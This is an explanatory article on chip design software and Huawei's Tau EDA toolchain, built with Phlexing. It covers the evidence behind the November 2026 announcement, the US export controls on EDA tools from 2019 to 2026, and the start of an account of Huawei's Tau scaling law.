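# Huawei's Tau EDA: A Chinese Chip Design Toolchain Built Around the Tau Scaling Law

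## What does chip design software do, and who makes it?

On 24 November 2026, the Hangzhou software company Phlexing announced at a Huawei forum in Beijing that it and Huawei had linked chip design programs from several Chinese makers into one working chain called Tau EDA. The two firms had tried the chain on an actual chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) and 凤凰网's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026).

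Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software engineers use to design a chip, check it and prepare it for manufacture. In the 1960s and 1970s, people did this work by hand. Technicians cut the pattern of each layer out of red film with knives, and a camera then shrank the result up to a hundredfold (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, *The EDA Primer*, 2026). AMD's MI455X, a 2026 AI processor, has 320 billion transistors. A design of that size passes through a long sequence of programs, each working on files that an earlier one produced.

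### From code to layout

*Physical Design of UET-RVMCU* (Azhar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) describes a small student project in Lahore that used only free software to turn written code into a finished chip layout. The chip is a 32-bit microcontroller, a simple processor with its memory and input and output pins on one chip, and the layout covers at most 4 square millimetres.

Engineers start with a specification that sets out which instructions the processor must execute, how many pins it has and how much area it may fill. They turn it into code in a hardware description language, in this case Verilog. The code describes registers, which store bits and change on the tick of a clock, and the logic that computes new values between ticks. Engineers call this level of description register transfer level (RTL). A software simulator then runs the code, applies inputs and compares the outputs with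 the expected ones. According to Wong and colleagues, this verification takes up to 70% of the total project effort on commercial chips. The next step takes in the RTL code and a short constraints file that specifies, among other things, how fast the clock must run.

Logic synthesis converts the code into gates. A synthesis program typically first rewrites the logic in an abstract form, for example as a network of AND gates and inverters. It then shortens the longest chains in that network and replaces the pieces with standard cells, the ready-made gates in the factory's catalogue, as *AutoEDA* (2025) describes. The output is a netlist, a list of every gate and every connection between gates. The Lahore team hit its first obstacle at this step, when its synthesis program, Yosys, rejected a passage of Verilog that combined the reset signal with another signal in one condition. The students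 had to rewrite the code because they couldn't lay out the chip without a netlist.

Placement and routing turn the netlist into a physical layout. Engineers first divide the chip's area among the large blocks. The software then places each gate, builds the branching network that delivers the clock signal, and draws the metal wires. In the Lahore design, each of the four memory banks had its own read and write ports, and so many wires converged on the banks that legal paths were hard for the router to find. Automatic placement of the blocks made the crowding worse. The students finally arranged the blocks by eye in Inkscape, a general drawing program, and copied the coordinates into the tool's configuration file.

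### Sign-off and tape-out

The finished layout is a set of shapes, and engineers still have to check that a chip with these shapes would work. They call the final round of checks sign-off.

It begins with parasitic extraction, which calculates the unwanted resistance and capacitance of each wire from the layout. The resulting file goes to the timing analyser, which adds up the delays along every path between two registers. For each path the following must hold:

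clock period ≥ gate delays + wire delays + setup time

Setup time is the short interval before the clock tick when data must already be stable. If the slowest path takes 0.2 nanoseconds in all, the chip can run at 5 GHz with no margin left. On advanced processes, wires cause more delay than gates, according to Wong and colleagues, so timing analysis is very unreliable without good extraction data.

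A power integrity check calculates where the voltage in a chip's supply wires would drop too far and where the current would slowly wear the metal away. It uses the layout, the resistance of those wires and a record of how often each signal switches. The Lahore paper does not list this check, but designers of large processors need it because dense arithmetic units draw heavy current from a small area of the supply grid.

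Physical verification has two main parts. The design rule check compares every shape with the factory's limits on width, spacing and density. The layout versus schematic check reconstructs a netlist from the drawn shapes and compares it with the netlist that synthesis produced, which exposes any short circuit or missing connection. When all checks pass, engineers export the layout in a format called GDSII, which dates from 1978, and send it to the factory. This release is called the tape-out, a name left over from the days of magnetic tape. The Lahore team has its GDSII file and plans to have the chip made.

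A design flow works only if each program can read what the others write. Free design flows combine programs from several independent groups. In the flow that *Insights from Basilisk* (2024) describes, OpenRCX does the extraction, Magic writes the factory file and checks the design rules, and Netgen compares layout with schematic. The programs must agree on wire names as well as file formats. If the extraction program names a wire differently from the netlist, the timing analyser cannot assign the resistance to the right path. The developers of the free tools began with separate programs, each with its own data structures, and later had to build a common database and a layer of scripts to connect them.

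Only some handovers between tools have good common standards. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) describes running the same designs through free and commercial tools. The same constraints file worked in both, but simulation with realistic delays was possible only in the commercial environment. A commercial design cannot go to the factory with a check missing, so someone has to write a converter or buy another program. China's design software has this problem on a larger scale. In *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*, a report for the broker China Galaxy Securities, 吴 and 胡 (2025) blame mismatched data formats and interfaces for Chinese tools' failure to form a toolchain.

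### The factory's rules

From synthesis onward, every program needs facts about the factory that will make the chip. The factory supplies them in a process design kit, or PDK. The kit contains the outlines and pin positions of the standard cells, tables of their speed and power use, electrical models of the transistors, and the design rules. It also contains extraction files, which the software uses to calculate the resistance and capacitance of a wire in that process. The speed tables come in many versions because a cell runs slower when it is hot, when the voltage is low, or when manufacturing has drifted.

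All of these facts change from one process to the next. Two factories can deposit metal of different thickness, which gives wires with the same drawn width different resistance. An extraction program that is accurate for one process may therefore be wrong for the other, so toolmakers and factories qualify a tool separately for each process by running it with the new kit and comparing its results with measurements or a trusted reference. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the start of joint work on a kit at 24 months before production, and counts more than 25,000 design rules in a 3-nanometre process. Intel's customers had an early version (0.3) of the kit for its 18A process in September 2022, and Intel released version 1.0 in July 2024. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC certifies complete design flows for its newest processes together with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.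 ABI Research reported that TSMC expanded this work in September 2025.

Factories share their kits only under confidentiality agreements. The Lahore students did not have to sign one because Google and the American manufacturer SkyWater had published a complete kit for an old 130-nanometre process in 2020.

Mistakes become much more expensive to fix after tape-out. Before it, a fix takes engineers' time and another run of the software. Afterwards, the factory makes masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and first chips typically take 8 to 12 weeks to come back. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a mask set for a leading-edge process costs $40 million, and that a full second attempt costs $50–100 million and adds 6 to 12 months of delay. A repair is cheaper if designers can make it by rewiring spare gates they scattered across the chip, because they then need new masks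 for only some of the metal layers. Most teams budget for several rounds of revision; Intel's long-delayed Sapphire Rapids server processor reached a version called E5.

### Three suppliers

Three companies sell most of this software. Synopsys, founded in 1986, released the first commercial synthesis program a year later. Cadence was formed by a merger in 1988 and became known for its layout software. Siemens EDA is the former Mentor Graphics, an American company that the German group Siemens bought in 2017 for $4.5 billion.

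The three companies' combined market share depends on what is counted. TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025) puts it at 74% worldwide in 2024. Kundojjala and colleagues put it at more than 85% of a market of about $18 billion in 2025. That figure includes Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in July 2025, as well as emulation hardware and licensed design blocks, which chip companies buy ready-made. These blocks made up 41% of industry revenue in the first quarter of 2026, while software for physical design and verification made up 13%, according to the ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026). The best available figures for China come from a Chinese research institute, cited by 吴 and 胡.

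| Supplier | World revenue, 2025 | Share of $18 billion | World share, 2024 (TrendForce) | Share in China, 2024 (吴 and 胡) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synopsys | $8.0 billion, with Ansys | 44% | 32% | 32% (Ansys: a further 4.8%) |
| Cadence | $5.3 billion | 29% | 29% | 29.1% |
| Siemens EDA | $2.2–2.5 billion (estimate) | 12–14% | 13% | 16.6% |

The largest Chinese supplier, Empyrean, had 5.9% of its home market in 2024. The figures in the Chinese column are probably more out of date than the others. Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22% in its 2025 financial year as export restrictions tightened and local companies gained ground with older processes.

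Market totals also don't show that a single product dominates some design steps. Kundojjala and colleagues report that on processes of 7 nanometres and below, Synopsys's PrimeTime has more than 90% of timing analysis and its Design Compiler has about 85% of synthesis. Siemens's Calibre has over 85% of physical verification. Simulation is more evenly split, with 45–50% for Synopsys and 40–45% for Cadence. The established products for extraction and power integrity, the two jobs Phlexing's programs do, are StarRC and RedHawk, both now owned by Synopsys.

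### Why customers rarely switch

Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Cadence and Synopsys keep more than 95% of the customers for their core tools each year, and more than 99% for sign-off. This is partly because factories specify which sign-off programs they accept. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a layout that passes Calibre. A rival could write a better checker and still sell none to these factories' customers until the factories agreed to accept its results.

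Small companies have trouble getting that agreement. A factory has limited engineering time for toolmakers, and 吴 and 胡 observe that young firms with little business struggle to get any of it. Established suppliers see each new kit early and can adapt their programs before customers start designing. A newcomer gets the kit late, so its tool is less accurate on the new process, which gives the factory less reason to help next time.

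A design team that replaces one program must redo the steps that follow it. A new synthesis program, for example, produces a different netlist, so the team must repeat placement, routing, sign-off and physical verification. The team's scripts and file converters are also built for the old program, and its engineers are used to it. Wong and colleagues write that the choice between the two leading placement and routing programs, one from Synopsys and one from Cadence, often depends on which one the team knows better.

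The possible savings from switching suppliers are small compared with the risk. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, a chip company without its own factories spends $80,000–150,000 per engineer a year on tools, licensed blocks and verification, or $16–30 million for a team of 200. Even if a cheaper supplier halved that bill, a single extra tape-out at $50–100 million would wipe out several years of savings. Many customers who say they are evaluating a competitor are bargaining, and they stop once their current supplier offers 15–25% off. There is also little discontent for a newcomer to exploit, according to an interview published by SEMI, the semiconductor trade association.

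Placement and routing is the only step in which market shares have moved much in the past decade. Cadence launched a new program for this step, Innovus, in 2015, and within five years had taken 10 to 15 percentage points of the market from Synopsys because Innovus produced better chips in less time. Cadence, though, was already one of the suppliers that the factories worked with.

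## What exactly was announced in November 2026?

The claim that Chinese chip design tools now form a working chain comes from one talk. He Qing, chairman and general manager of Phlexing, gave it as an outside partner at the Beijing forum, Huawei's seventh on innovation and intellectual property. Most of the forum was about patents. According to 法治网's *对外专利许可协议累计金额超69亿美元|华为第七届创新和知识产权论坛成功举办* (2026), Fan Zhiyong, Huawei's chief intellectual property officer, said in his welcome that the company's licensing contracts were worth $6.9 billion so far and that it had more than 165,000 patents in force. Huawei's researchers presented work on the Tau scaling law, chip interconnects, optical links and 6G.

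Phlexing (杭州行芯科技有限公司) makes sign-off software. Its two main products are GloryEX, for parasitic extraction, and GloryBolt, for power integrity. It has partnered with Huawei since 2019, according to a report from the trade publication AET, reprinted as 中华网's *华为携手行芯推出“韬EDA”* (2026). The reporters who covered the forum didn't give Phlexing's founding date, name its owners or mention any investment by Huawei, so it is unclear whether Huawei holds a stake.

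### He Qing's presentation

The fullest account of the talk is 网易's *华为与行芯科技打造“韬EDA”，实现行业首次国产EDA工具串链成功* (2026), an article by the technology site IT Home. The talk's title combined a Confucian saying, that a craftsman must first sharpen his tools, with the English phrase "3D-Native τ-Aware Signoff". Roughly, this means final checks written for stacked chips from the start and focused on signal delay. He Qing said that Phlexing had finished such tools using its own technology. He presented Tau EDA as the Chinese toolset for "Tau chips", meaning chips that follow Huawei's law, and as the product of several years of joint work.

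The work is much older than the Tau name. Huawei made the Tau law public in May 2026, seven years into the partnership. 凤凰网 reported that the two companies launched both tools at the November announcement, but that cannot be right for GloryEX, which had already won a product innovation award at the 2025 China Chip awards. The new part of the announcement was the claim about the toolchain.

He Qing also said that the joint projects added 27 new product functions in 2025 and 37 in 2026, with 30 more planned for 2027. These figures are hard to interpret because a "function" could be a whole new kind of analysis or an extra option in an existing one, and the published accounts give no examples. The figures also seem to concern Phlexing's own tools, since IT Home connects them with the progress of those tools from the laboratory towards mass production. They don't show how many steps of a design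 flow the toolchain covers.

Huawei then connected Phlexing's tools to other Chinese design tools and completed the chain on a real project, working with a chip designer and several factories and packaging plants. He Qing described this as the industry's first successful linking of domestic EDA tools.

The reports cite no outside confirmation of the "first", and nobody could check it without a definition. Huawei had already said in March 2023 that it and domestic partners had built the tools for designing 14-nanometre chips, according to TechCentral's *Huawei touts progress in chip design work* (2023). If those tools could take a design from start to finish, they have a better claim to being first. He Qing's description makes more sense if the earlier tools were still separate programs, or if he meant only stacked chips.

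### Huawei's account and the later reports

Huawei's own description of the forum appears to have been far more modest. The closest text to such a description is 王 (2026), *卓越创新、开放共赢 华为举办第七届创新和知识产权论坛*, which China National Radio's website published on 26 November and labelled commercial information. Its opening paragraph matches the one in 法治网's article of the day before almost word for word, so both are probably based on a Huawei press release.

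That text mentions He Qing in only one sentence, together with a speaker from the Japanese company Yamaichi Electronics. Both talked about working with Huawei, He Qing on Tau EDA and the Yamaichi speaker on optical components that sit close to the chip. The sentence appears in the context of Huawei's openness to partners, including foreign ones, and doesn't mention a linked chain, a real chip project or an industry first. The omission is not a denial, since a press text about patents may have had no room for the details of design software. Still, the big claims rest on the word of Phlexing's chairman.

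According to 中华网, Liu Yu, an architect of Huawei's Kirin phone chips, said the company had made major changes to its design flow to bring its own chips back. Liu said Huawei had overcome eight technical challenges in a programme covering architecture, design, manufacturing process and EDA tools. This supports the idea of a long internal effort, but Liu did not say, at least in that report, that the linked chain had produced any of those chips.

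The press accounts also disagree on whether Huawei has finished linking Phlexing's software with that of other Chinese suppliers. IT Home reports that it has. 中华网 reports that Huawei is still connecting the software and is running "tool training" in real projects. Training engineers on a project falls well short of finishing a design with the tools. 凤凰网 agrees with IT Home and reports a completed validation. TechNode relied on IT Home, so it adds no independent support.

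News sites use the name Tau EDA differently. 凤凰网 uses it for the whole toolchain, including other companies' programs. 中华网 uses it for the tools that Phlexing and Huawei developed together, and treats the connection to other suppliers as a separate effort. A reader told that "Tau EDA" is ready could therefore think this means either a pair of sign-off tools or a complete replacement for American software.

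### What "linking the chain" could mean

IT Home calls the achievement 串链 ("stringing together into a chain"), a term engineers could use for results of very different sizes.

| Possible meaning | What it requires | What the accounts contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs exchange files | Common formats and matching wire names | Supported by all accounts that treat the linking as complete |
| A design passes through every step | A Chinese program for each step, from synthesis to physical verification | Unclear: no list of steps |
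| The results are accurate | Comparison with a trusted tool or with measurements | No figures |
| A factory accepts the checks | Qualification for that factory's process | Factories took part, but no report of acceptance |
| Tape-out | Release of the finished design to a factory | No report |
| Working chips | Manufacture and measurement | No report |

The first row requires only that GloryEX be linked to another Chinese company's timing analyser, which means the analyser can read GloryEX's output and match the wire names. The layout itself could have come from Cadence's placement and routing program.

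The partners' use of a real chip project makes the test more meaningful. Real designs produce huge files and awkward special cases, which can easily break a link that works on a small demonstration circuit. But engineers can also test new tools on a real project without depending on them, by finishing the chip with their established software, running the new chain on the same data and comparing the results. This would be the sensible way to begin, given the cost of a failed tape-out, and an engineer could truthfully call it a test on a real project.

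The involvement of factories and packaging plants suggests that the partners did more than convert files. The factories probably supplied process data for the extraction and power checks. 凤凰网 reported that Phlexing and Huawei have been developing, since 2024, a shared design kit for chips that combine several processes. None of this shows whether a factory would now manufacture a chip based on the chain's checks alone.

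Evidence from outside the project suggests that a complete toolchain is possible but a competitive one is doubtful. On 8 October, less than seven weeks before the forum, Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier of chip design software, announced that it was paying about 149 million yuan for 6.9% of 芯行纪, a maker of placement and routing software, to fill a gap in its own range quickly. In its filing, summarised by 陈 (2026) in *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪*, Empyrean describes 芯行纪's tool as functionally complete and says that well-known Chinese chip designers have validated it. Huawei could therefore have found a domestic program for this step. But Empyrean also concedes that Chinese placement and routing tools in general still trail foreign ones.

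Tom's Hardware's *Peking University builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's LogicFolding architecture* is harsher, reporting that no Chinese EDA company has a full digital flow that can compete with Western suppliers' on advanced processes, and that chipmakers trust a tool only after thousands of tape-outs. Huawei may have got around the lack of a competitive full flow by combining several companies' tools, but it cannot have earned chipmakers' trust with one project.

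Based on the November accounts, several Chinese programs, including Phlexing's, probably exchanged data successfully on a real design. Anything beyond that, including a tape-out, is a guess.

### What the companies did not disclose

凤凰网's report of 26 November, two days after the talk, added the starting date of the shared design kit but left the main gaps open:

- Nobody named the chip or the company that designed it. Huawei is the obvious candidate. 中华网 wrote that Tau EDA clears the way for Huawei's next phone and server chips, without saying that one of them was the test case. None of the accounts of the talk connects the project with Huawei's Ascend AI processors.
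- The process node is unknown, and so are the factories. A chain that works on an old 28-nanometre process would be useful to many Chinese companies, but it would not show that Huawei can design its most advanced chips with it. 凤凰网 wrote that the tools are also meant for 3D stacking and for hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon through direct copper contacts. It did not say whether the project chip used either.
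- The other suppliers remain anonymous. There is no shortage of candidates, since Chinese toolmakers had publicly embraced the Tau law by June, as Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, reported. Empyrean had by then presented Argus, a physical verification program for stacked chips, according to Digital Today's *China's EDA industry joins Huawei's Tau Scaling 3D chip push*. But no report places Empyrean or Argus in the chain.
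- He Qing spoke of linking domestic tools, and no account has him saying that the project used only domestic tools. Engineers may have done one or more steps with foreign software.
- There are no benchmark results. To judge the chain, a chip designer would want to know how far its delay and voltage figures differ from those of a reference tool, how long it runs on a large design, and how fast and how big the resulting chip is.

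The missing list of foreign tools matters most for judging Huawei's independence. Even if nine out of ten design steps run on Chinese software, a foreign supplier can stop the design by withdrawing its program for the tenth if that program has no Chinese substitute.

### Did Huawei name the suppliers it wants to replace?

In the published accounts of the forum, neither He Qing nor anyone from Huawei names Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. The press text and the reports by IT Home, TechNode and 凤凰网 mention no foreign supplier. Only 中华网's report names Synopsys and Cadence, in the reporter's own background sentence about the companies that have long dominated the market for advanced design tools. That sentence does not mention Siemens.

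The reporter also supplied the motive, writing that Huawei has worked to depend less on outside design software since it lost access to American technology in 2019. According to the article, Huang Yu, chief scientist for EDA in Huawei's semiconductor business, said at an industry fair in October that EDA tools were the biggest challenge for the Tau law, ahead of problems with manufacturing, engineering and system design. Huang did not name a supplier either.

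It is therefore a reasonable inference that Huawei wants to replace the three Western suppliers. He Qing stressed that the tools were domestic, and GloryEX and GloryBolt do the same work as Synopsys's StarRC and RedHawk. The evidence is weaker for Cadence and Siemens. Siemens is strongest in physical verification, and nobody has said whether the toolchain includes a Chinese program for that step.

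## Why does Huawei need an alternative to American design tools?

Since May 2019, American companies have needed a government licence to supply Huawei with chip design software, which the government refuses by default. A year later, the United States extended its rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei. Later controls on design software, including those of 2025, affected other Chinese companies more than Huawei, which had already lost access.

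### The Entity List of May 2019

The Entity List names foreign organisations that American officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates on the list from 16 May 2019 (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). The affiliates included HiSilicon, which designs Huawei's chips. BIS based the decision on a 13-count indictment in New York that included charges of breaching American sanctions on Iran.

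Anyone sending a listed company an item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) needs a licence. Such items include everything of American origin, wherever it is, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. For Huawei, BIS set a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses a licence by default unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

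The listing cut Huawei off from all three main sources of design software. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens runs its design software business from Oregon. 吴 and 胡 report that suppliers stopped supplying Huawei after the listing. The rules also cover updates, so Huawei lost access to patches and new versions as well as new programs.

Cadence was later penalized for ignoring a similar listing. In July 2025 it admitted 56 violations between 2015 and 2020, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It had sold design tools and technology worth $45.3 million to China's National University of Defense Technology, a listed military university that bought under another name. The case did not involve Huawei, but it shows that the list covers ordinary design software and that a listed buyer could still obtain it for five years.

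### The 2020 rules on chips made abroad

The 2019 listing left a large gap because factories outside the United States could still make chips that Huawei had designed, as TSMC did for Huawei's phones. BIS set out to close this gap in Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), which took effect on 15 May 2020. The rule extended the foreign direct product rule, under which American export law can cover a product made abroad because of the technology behind it.

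The May 2020 rule applied to Huawei's chips in two ways. First, if Huawei used certain American software or technology to develop a chip, the design itself was subject to American rules. BIS gave electronic design automation as its example. Second, a chip made to a Huawei design needed a licence if the factory used American machines, or foreign machines derived from American technology, for any essential step, including testing.

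Huawei needed Chinese design tools to escape American control, but those tools alone were not enough. If Huawei had designed a chip in June 2020 with a Synopsys program it bought legally in 2018, the foreign factory would have needed a licence to deliver the chip because of that program. Even if Huawei had used only Chinese software, the factory would have needed a licence because of its machines.

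BIS allowed a short transition. Factories that had started production before 15 May could deliver the chips until 14 September 2020.

Some public comments on the rule warned that Huawei could still buy foreign chips designed by other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), in force from 17 August, which dropped the condition that Huawei had to have designed the chip. The rule now applied whenever Huawei was the buyer, the end user or another party to the deal, or the chip would go into a Huawei product.

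BIS explained that it also wanted to stop listed companies from getting their own chips made with a factory's design rules if those rules came from American software. An industry association asked for an exemption for older technology, including some analogue chips on processes such as 28 and 130 nanometres. BIS refused, but promised to judge applications case by case if the products could support only mobile networks older than 5G.

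The August rule also ended a temporary licence for maintaining Huawei's existing networks and phones. That mattered to phone companies but had little to do with chip design.

After August 2020, Huawei needed both a factory willing to make its chips and design software that worked with that factory's design kit. If it moved to a Chinese factory, its former American suppliers could no longer help it adapt their tools to the new kit. The rules also cover transfers within a country, so a Chinese factory with American machines formally needs a licence to make Huawei's chips too, but American officials have far less power to enforce this inside China.

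### The 2022 control on gate-all-around software

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one part, the gate, controls the current through another, the channel. In a gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET), the gate surrounds the channel completely, so it can shut off the current more reliably when the transistor is very small. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) calls this design key to processes of 3 nanometres and below.

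The 2022 rule requires a licence for software "specially designed" for developing chips with such transistors. It applies only to software that either takes a design from register transfer level to the finished GDSII layout or optimises its power or timing. The control took effect on 14 October 2022. The United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, had agreed on it in December 2021.

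The rule is hard to apply. BIS acknowledged that design programs differ in what they can do rather than in the kind of chip they are for, and that it can be difficult to tell whether a program is "specially designed" for gate-all-around chips. It asked the industry which features would identify such a program.

The new control barely changed Huawei's legal position, because its suppliers already needed a licence for everything they sold it. It also had little immediate practical effect, because Huawei could not get the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading factories use to make such small transistors. Chinese companies outside the Entity List had more to lose, since they could still buy American design software before the control took effect.

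Two later restrictions depend on what the customer intends to do. According to 吴 and 胡, exporters have needed a licence since October 2022 to supply any controlled item to a Chinese buyer they know develops or produces chips on an advanced process. In December 2024, BIS added a licence requirement for design software that the exporter knows will be used to design such chips.

### Forty days in 2025

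In a letter on 23 May 2025, BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply its design software if any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025) describes the filing in which Cadence disclosed the letter. The letter covered two codes in the American export control list, 3D991 for software and 3E991 for technology, which include ordinary design tools for both old and new processes.

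Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025) reports that Siemens confirmed the government had informed the industry of the controls that day. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, the day after it published its financial forecast. It suspended the forecast for the quarter and the full year (Synopsys, 2025), while Cadence left its own unchanged.

Officials had usually used such letters to require licences for sales to particular customers, but these named a whole country, which *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025) called a novel use. BIS justified the letters by citing the risk of military use. Kirkland & Ellis also saw them as leverage in talks with China over rare earth minerals, and wrote that the government might withdraw them if relations improved.

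After the letters, Chinese customers could still design chips with software already installed on their own computers, but they could not get updates, patches or other services. They could cope with a short interruption, but a long one would have left them with ageing tools that did not support new processes.

BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July, forty days after the first letter. Synopsys (2025) announced that the change took effect immediately and that the company was restoring access. Cadence reported the same in a filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. 吴 and 胡 write that Siemens resumed full service to its Chinese customers.

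Huawei gained nothing from the withdrawal, because the July letters cancelled only the May licence requirement, and its suppliers had already needed a licence under the Entity List. Chinese chip designers not on the list went without updates for about six weeks, whereas Huawei had by then gone without them for six years, unless BIS had granted its suppliers undisclosed licences.

The episode probably helped Huawei indirectly. Chinese companies that had been content with American tools learned that they could suddenly lose support, which gave them a reason to try domestic ones. Chinese toolmakers badly need these customers, because they improve their tools by working on real designs.

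### Which rules apply in late 2026?

The table compares Huawei with a Chinese chip designer that is not on the Entity List.

| Rule | Huawei | Unlisted Chinese designer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List, 2019 | Licence for all American items; presumption of denial | No effect |
| Foreign direct product rules, 2020 | Licence for foreign chips made with American software or machines | Only for deals that involve Huawei or chips for its products |
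| Gate-all-around software, 2022 | Licence, which the listing already required | Licence |
| Advanced-process rules, 2022–2024 | Licence, which the listing already required | Licence if the supplier knows of such work |
| Letters to toolmakers, 2025 | No practical change | Licence for forty days, then withdrawn |

吴 and 胡 write that in July 2025 the United States freed only the tools for older processes and kept strict control of those for processes below 7 nanometres. But neither Synopsys nor Cadence mentioned such an exception when they announced that BIS had cancelled the letters. The two analysts may have been thinking of the 2022 control and the advanced-process rules. These do restrict leading-edge work, but BIS had issued them separately, and the 2022 control depends on the type of transistor rather than on a 7-nanometre limit.

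The threat of wider controls returned on 10 October 2025, when President Trump announced export controls on "all critical software" from 1 November and an additional 100% tariff. According to 吴 and 胡, he did not carry them out.

The most recent major rule took effect on 19 November 2026, five days before the Tau EDA announcement. Its main changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), concern remote computing, exports of AI chips, the checks that chip factories must make on their customers, and the repeal of an older rule. None of them restricts design software or takes Huawei off the Entity List, but the customer checks do affect chip designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it wanted more oversight of companies from certain countries that have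 advanced chips made in third countries.

### What did Huawei keep using?

The Entity List restricts deliveries, so after May 2019 Huawei could in principle keep using the American design software already on its computers, as other Chinese companies did in 2025. But commercial design licences usually expire after a few years. An old version also lacks support for later manufacturing processes, although a factory can write its design kit so that an older program can read it.

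Public evidence doesn't show which versions of the American tools Huawei had, when its licences expired, whether BIS ever allowed a supplier to renew one, or how much design work other companies did for Huawei with their own tools. Huawei has continued to release new chips, so it must have had some working design flow throughout, but the chips don't reveal which programs its designers used. The designers could have combined old American tools, Chinese products and software that Huawei wrote itself.

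This uncertainty makes it hard to judge how much the November 2026 announcement matters. If Huawei had relied on old versions of American tools until recently, a working Chinese toolchain would solve a problem that was getting worse every year. If it had already replaced most of them, Tau EDA may be largely a new name for tools it was already using.

### How Huawei responded

Huawei began working with Phlexing in 2019, the year of the listing. It made its first big public claim about design software in March 2023, in a speech by Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen. Xu said that Huawei and its partners had largely localised the tools for 14-nanometre and older generations of chips, and would finish testing them that year.

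Huawei has not published the results of those tests or a list of the tools, so the claim remains unverified. The best available comparison is a survey, cited by 吴 and 胡 in December 2025, which found that Chinese tools generally supported processes down to 14 nanometres, and a few supported 7 nanometres. But the tools for digital chips, such as Huawei's processors, covered only about 80% of what designers need. The survey supports Xu's claim about the process generation but casts doubt on whether the toolset was complete. Huawei may have filled the gaps with internal tools that a survey of commercial products would miss.

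Design software also needs computers to run on. In April 2024 the Chinese company X-Epic presented verification software for servers with Huawei's own Kunpeng processors, according to TrendForce's *X-Epic Develops EDA Tool for Application in Huawei Kunpeng Ecosystem* (2024). X-Epic reported that its programs ran two to three times as fast as software not optimised for those servers. This is a modest standard because X-Epic did not compare them with American tools on Intel or AMD machines. TrendForce also wrote that export controls prevented Cadence and Synopsys from supplying China, which was true of Huawei in 2024 but not of most Chinese customers.

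In October 2025, Qiyunfang presented two design programs at a trade fair in Shenzhen. The company is a subsidiary of SiCarrier, which makes chip factory equipment and has close links to Huawei. One program is for drawing circuit diagrams and the other is for laying out printed circuit boards, which hold finished chips. Huawei needs such software for its phones and servers, and Cadence and Siemens are leading suppliers of it. But neither Qiyunfang program can turn Verilog into gates or check a processor's timing, so they do not fill any gap in the chip design flow.

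In July 2026 remarks on Huawei's internal network, the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, called the Tau law "the only path forward" for a company under siege (Cao, 2026, *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law*). He said other manufacturers could choose between several paths, while tens of thousands of Huawei employees had spent six years working on this one. He denied that Huawei wanted to disrupt or replace anything.

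Ren's remarks also serve as the preface to a book on Huawei's management, so they are not a careful history of the project. Still, six years before July 2026 is the summer of 2020, just after the first of the two direct product rules. The timing also fits the career of He Tingbo, the head of HiSilicon, who presented the Tau law in May 2026. *Can Huawei's 'chip queen' help China beat the US tech blockade?* (Cao, 2026) reports that she had been out of public view since 2019.

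These dates show that Huawei was looking for replacements for American design tools long before it built its Ascend superclusters, the large AI computers it calls SuperPoDs. Common accounts say its drive for self-reliance began with those machines, but it introduced the first, the CloudMatrix 384, only in 2025. By then it had worked with Phlexing for six years. It had claimed to have a set of 14-nanometre tools two years earlier, and had started on a shared design kit with Phlexing the year before. The superclusters may well have made domestic design tools more urgent, because each one needs hundreds of advanced processors.

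## What is the Tau scaling law?

The Tau scaling law is Huawei's proposal to measure progress in electronics by how quickly signals and data get through a system, instead of by how small the transistors are. He Tingbo presented it on 25 May 2026 in a keynote at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems (ISCAS). On the same day she posted the paper behind it, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, on ChinaXiv, the preprint server of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

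Tau (τ) is the usual symbol for a time constant. If a circuit charges a capacitance C through a resistance R, then τ = RC, and the voltage gets halfway to its final value after about 0.69τ. Digital gates respond to an input at roughly that halfway point, so a smaller τ lets the next gate switch sooner. The law is named after this quantity, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026). But He Tingbo also uses the letter for much longer delays, up to the roughly one second a data centre may take to respond.

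### What the July revision added

He Tingbo posted a revised paper on 3 July. According to 董, in *华为何庭波发布V2版“韬定律”论文 补充工程细节和实测数据*, the revision has eight chapters, new diagrams and a longer explanation of how closely the layers of a stacked chip must connect. It also has a table of the voltage, clock speed, power, area and power density of the Kirin 2026 phone processor and its predecessor.

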